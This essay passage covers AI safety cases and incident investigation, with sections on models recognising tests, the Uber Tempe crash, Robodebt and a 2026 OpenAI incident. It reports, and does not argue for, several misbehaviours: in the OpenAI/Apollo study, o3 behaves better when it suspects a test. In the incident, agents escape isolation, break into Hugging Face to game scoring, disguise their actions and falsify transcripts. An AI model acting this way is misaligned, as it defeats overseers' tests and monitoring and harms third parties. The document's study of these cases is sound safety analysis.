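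A reviewer then looks for weak points. The sampled conversations may differ from next year's, or the person who checked them may have missed something. Random output matters mainly to the second claim, but the operator would need to sample just as many conversations for that claim even if the agent were deterministic.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to the most capable general models, whose developers should be able to explain why they consider the models safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation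 or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring, an automatic pause when a run looks dangerous, and repeated attempts to break the company's containment. They cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

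OpenAI's own committees oversee these decisions, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator. Even outside review doesn't guarantee a good safety case. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

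### Models that recognize a test

A sample of test conversations is misleading if the model can tell them from real ones and behaves better in them. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell the difference. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. When each test was compared with each real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

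Those models are now more than a year old, and a model that recognizes a test when asked may not act on it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a second experiment, which examined how this recognition affects behavior. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

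Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases, recognizes 90% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognizes. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate, and a larger sample would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. Greedy decoding wouldn't help, because the model could still recognize tests from the input.

OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognize tests and stop when the rate passes a set threshold. Developers may miss some cases if they count only those where the model writes that it is being tested, because a model can recognize a test before it writes anything, as in Anthropic's blackmail test.

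### A car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's log.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her |
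|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path |

The NTSB used the log to identify a design decision, even though the changing labels look like random output. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

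The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but a camera inside the car showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that her phone was streaming a television program. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

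The investigators could find correctable faults because the log recorded the system's outputs and their timing, and the engineers could explain how the system used each output. They didn't have to explain why the system classified the sensor data as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software would therefore have handled that crash better, but the test covered only one situation, which the engineers knew about in advance.

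### A rule that anyone could check

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each two-week period, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total evenly among 26 periods and, unless the person proved otherwise, claimed back any benefits that the averaged income didn't allow.

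Suppose a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 periods, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in every period, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of those 13 periods. She receives a demand for $2,600 that she doesn't owe.

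The calculation is repeatable and simple enough for a schoolchild to explain. Yet the government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

The commission had the power to demand documents and question witnesses. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. The formula alone could show that the debts were wrong, but the commission learned from emails, legal advice and briefing papers how officials had allowed the scheme to start and continue. It also heard about young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It was confident that there had been other such deaths, but couldn't say how many.

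A rule like this would probably not count as AI under the EU AI Act, because people wrote all of it. The Act's requirements to keep logs and make outputs interpretable would then not apply, even though the scheme did more damage than many systems the Act covers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find weaknesses in software. Many copies of the models ran as agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, each published a report.

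When Hugging Face first investigated the break-in, it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model had produced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to start its own investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found an OpenAI server name in its records, which connected the two investigations.

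To find out why the agents had done this, investigators needed different records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

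Many agents had already found the answer they needed to pass. But they had read a description of the test online and wrote that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. They looked for a way to deceive the program, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about the scoring. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but METR's explanation fits better with OpenAI's own observation that most agents already had the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

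In this case, the agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and METR could compare what they wrote with what they did. METR also found that the agents tried hard to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. These findings help answer the objection that written reasoning is an unreliable basis for an explanation because models leave out much of what influences them.

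That second effort damaged the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained an action or result that an agent had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out others that were better hidden. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had restarted. METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

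The records were good but far too long for people to read in full. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to describe the attackers' conduct too favorably. METR found no deliberate deception by the agents but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

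METR also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. An investigator with access could have removed one message from an agent's input and checked whether the agent still joined the attack. An exact replay would have been difficult even with access, because each agent's input included messages from hundreds of other agents. Even with fixed seeds and batch-invariant software, every message would have to arrive at the same point in the agent's work.

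How training produced this behavior is still uncertain, and METR's investigation did not cover it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to probe the computer system had both become more common. It believes the messages began because it had trained models to cooperate on other tasks. This is plausible, but neither report describes a comparison with a model trained without those tasks. METR also doesn't know why so many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

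The incident also shows how the rule of three can fail. The rule assumes independent trials, which the test's designers had reason to expect from isolated agents. Once the agents shared what they found, one agent's discovery could change the behavior of hundreds of others.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to the message board. The on-call team then advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites several missed warnings in this incident as evidence that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew. As with Robodebt, useful records existed before most of the harm, but the people who could have stopped it didn't see them or didn't understand their importance.

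METR's investigation was less independent than the one in Tempe. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says the report mentions any removal that affected its conclusions, and admits that it considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called for "NTSB-level access", by law if necessary. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

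OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity to test its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolation and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI could run this test from the records alone, whether or not the agents would act the same way again. The test was easy, however, because the company already knew what to look for. In September, another model reached the internet during training in a way OpenAI had not planned. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.
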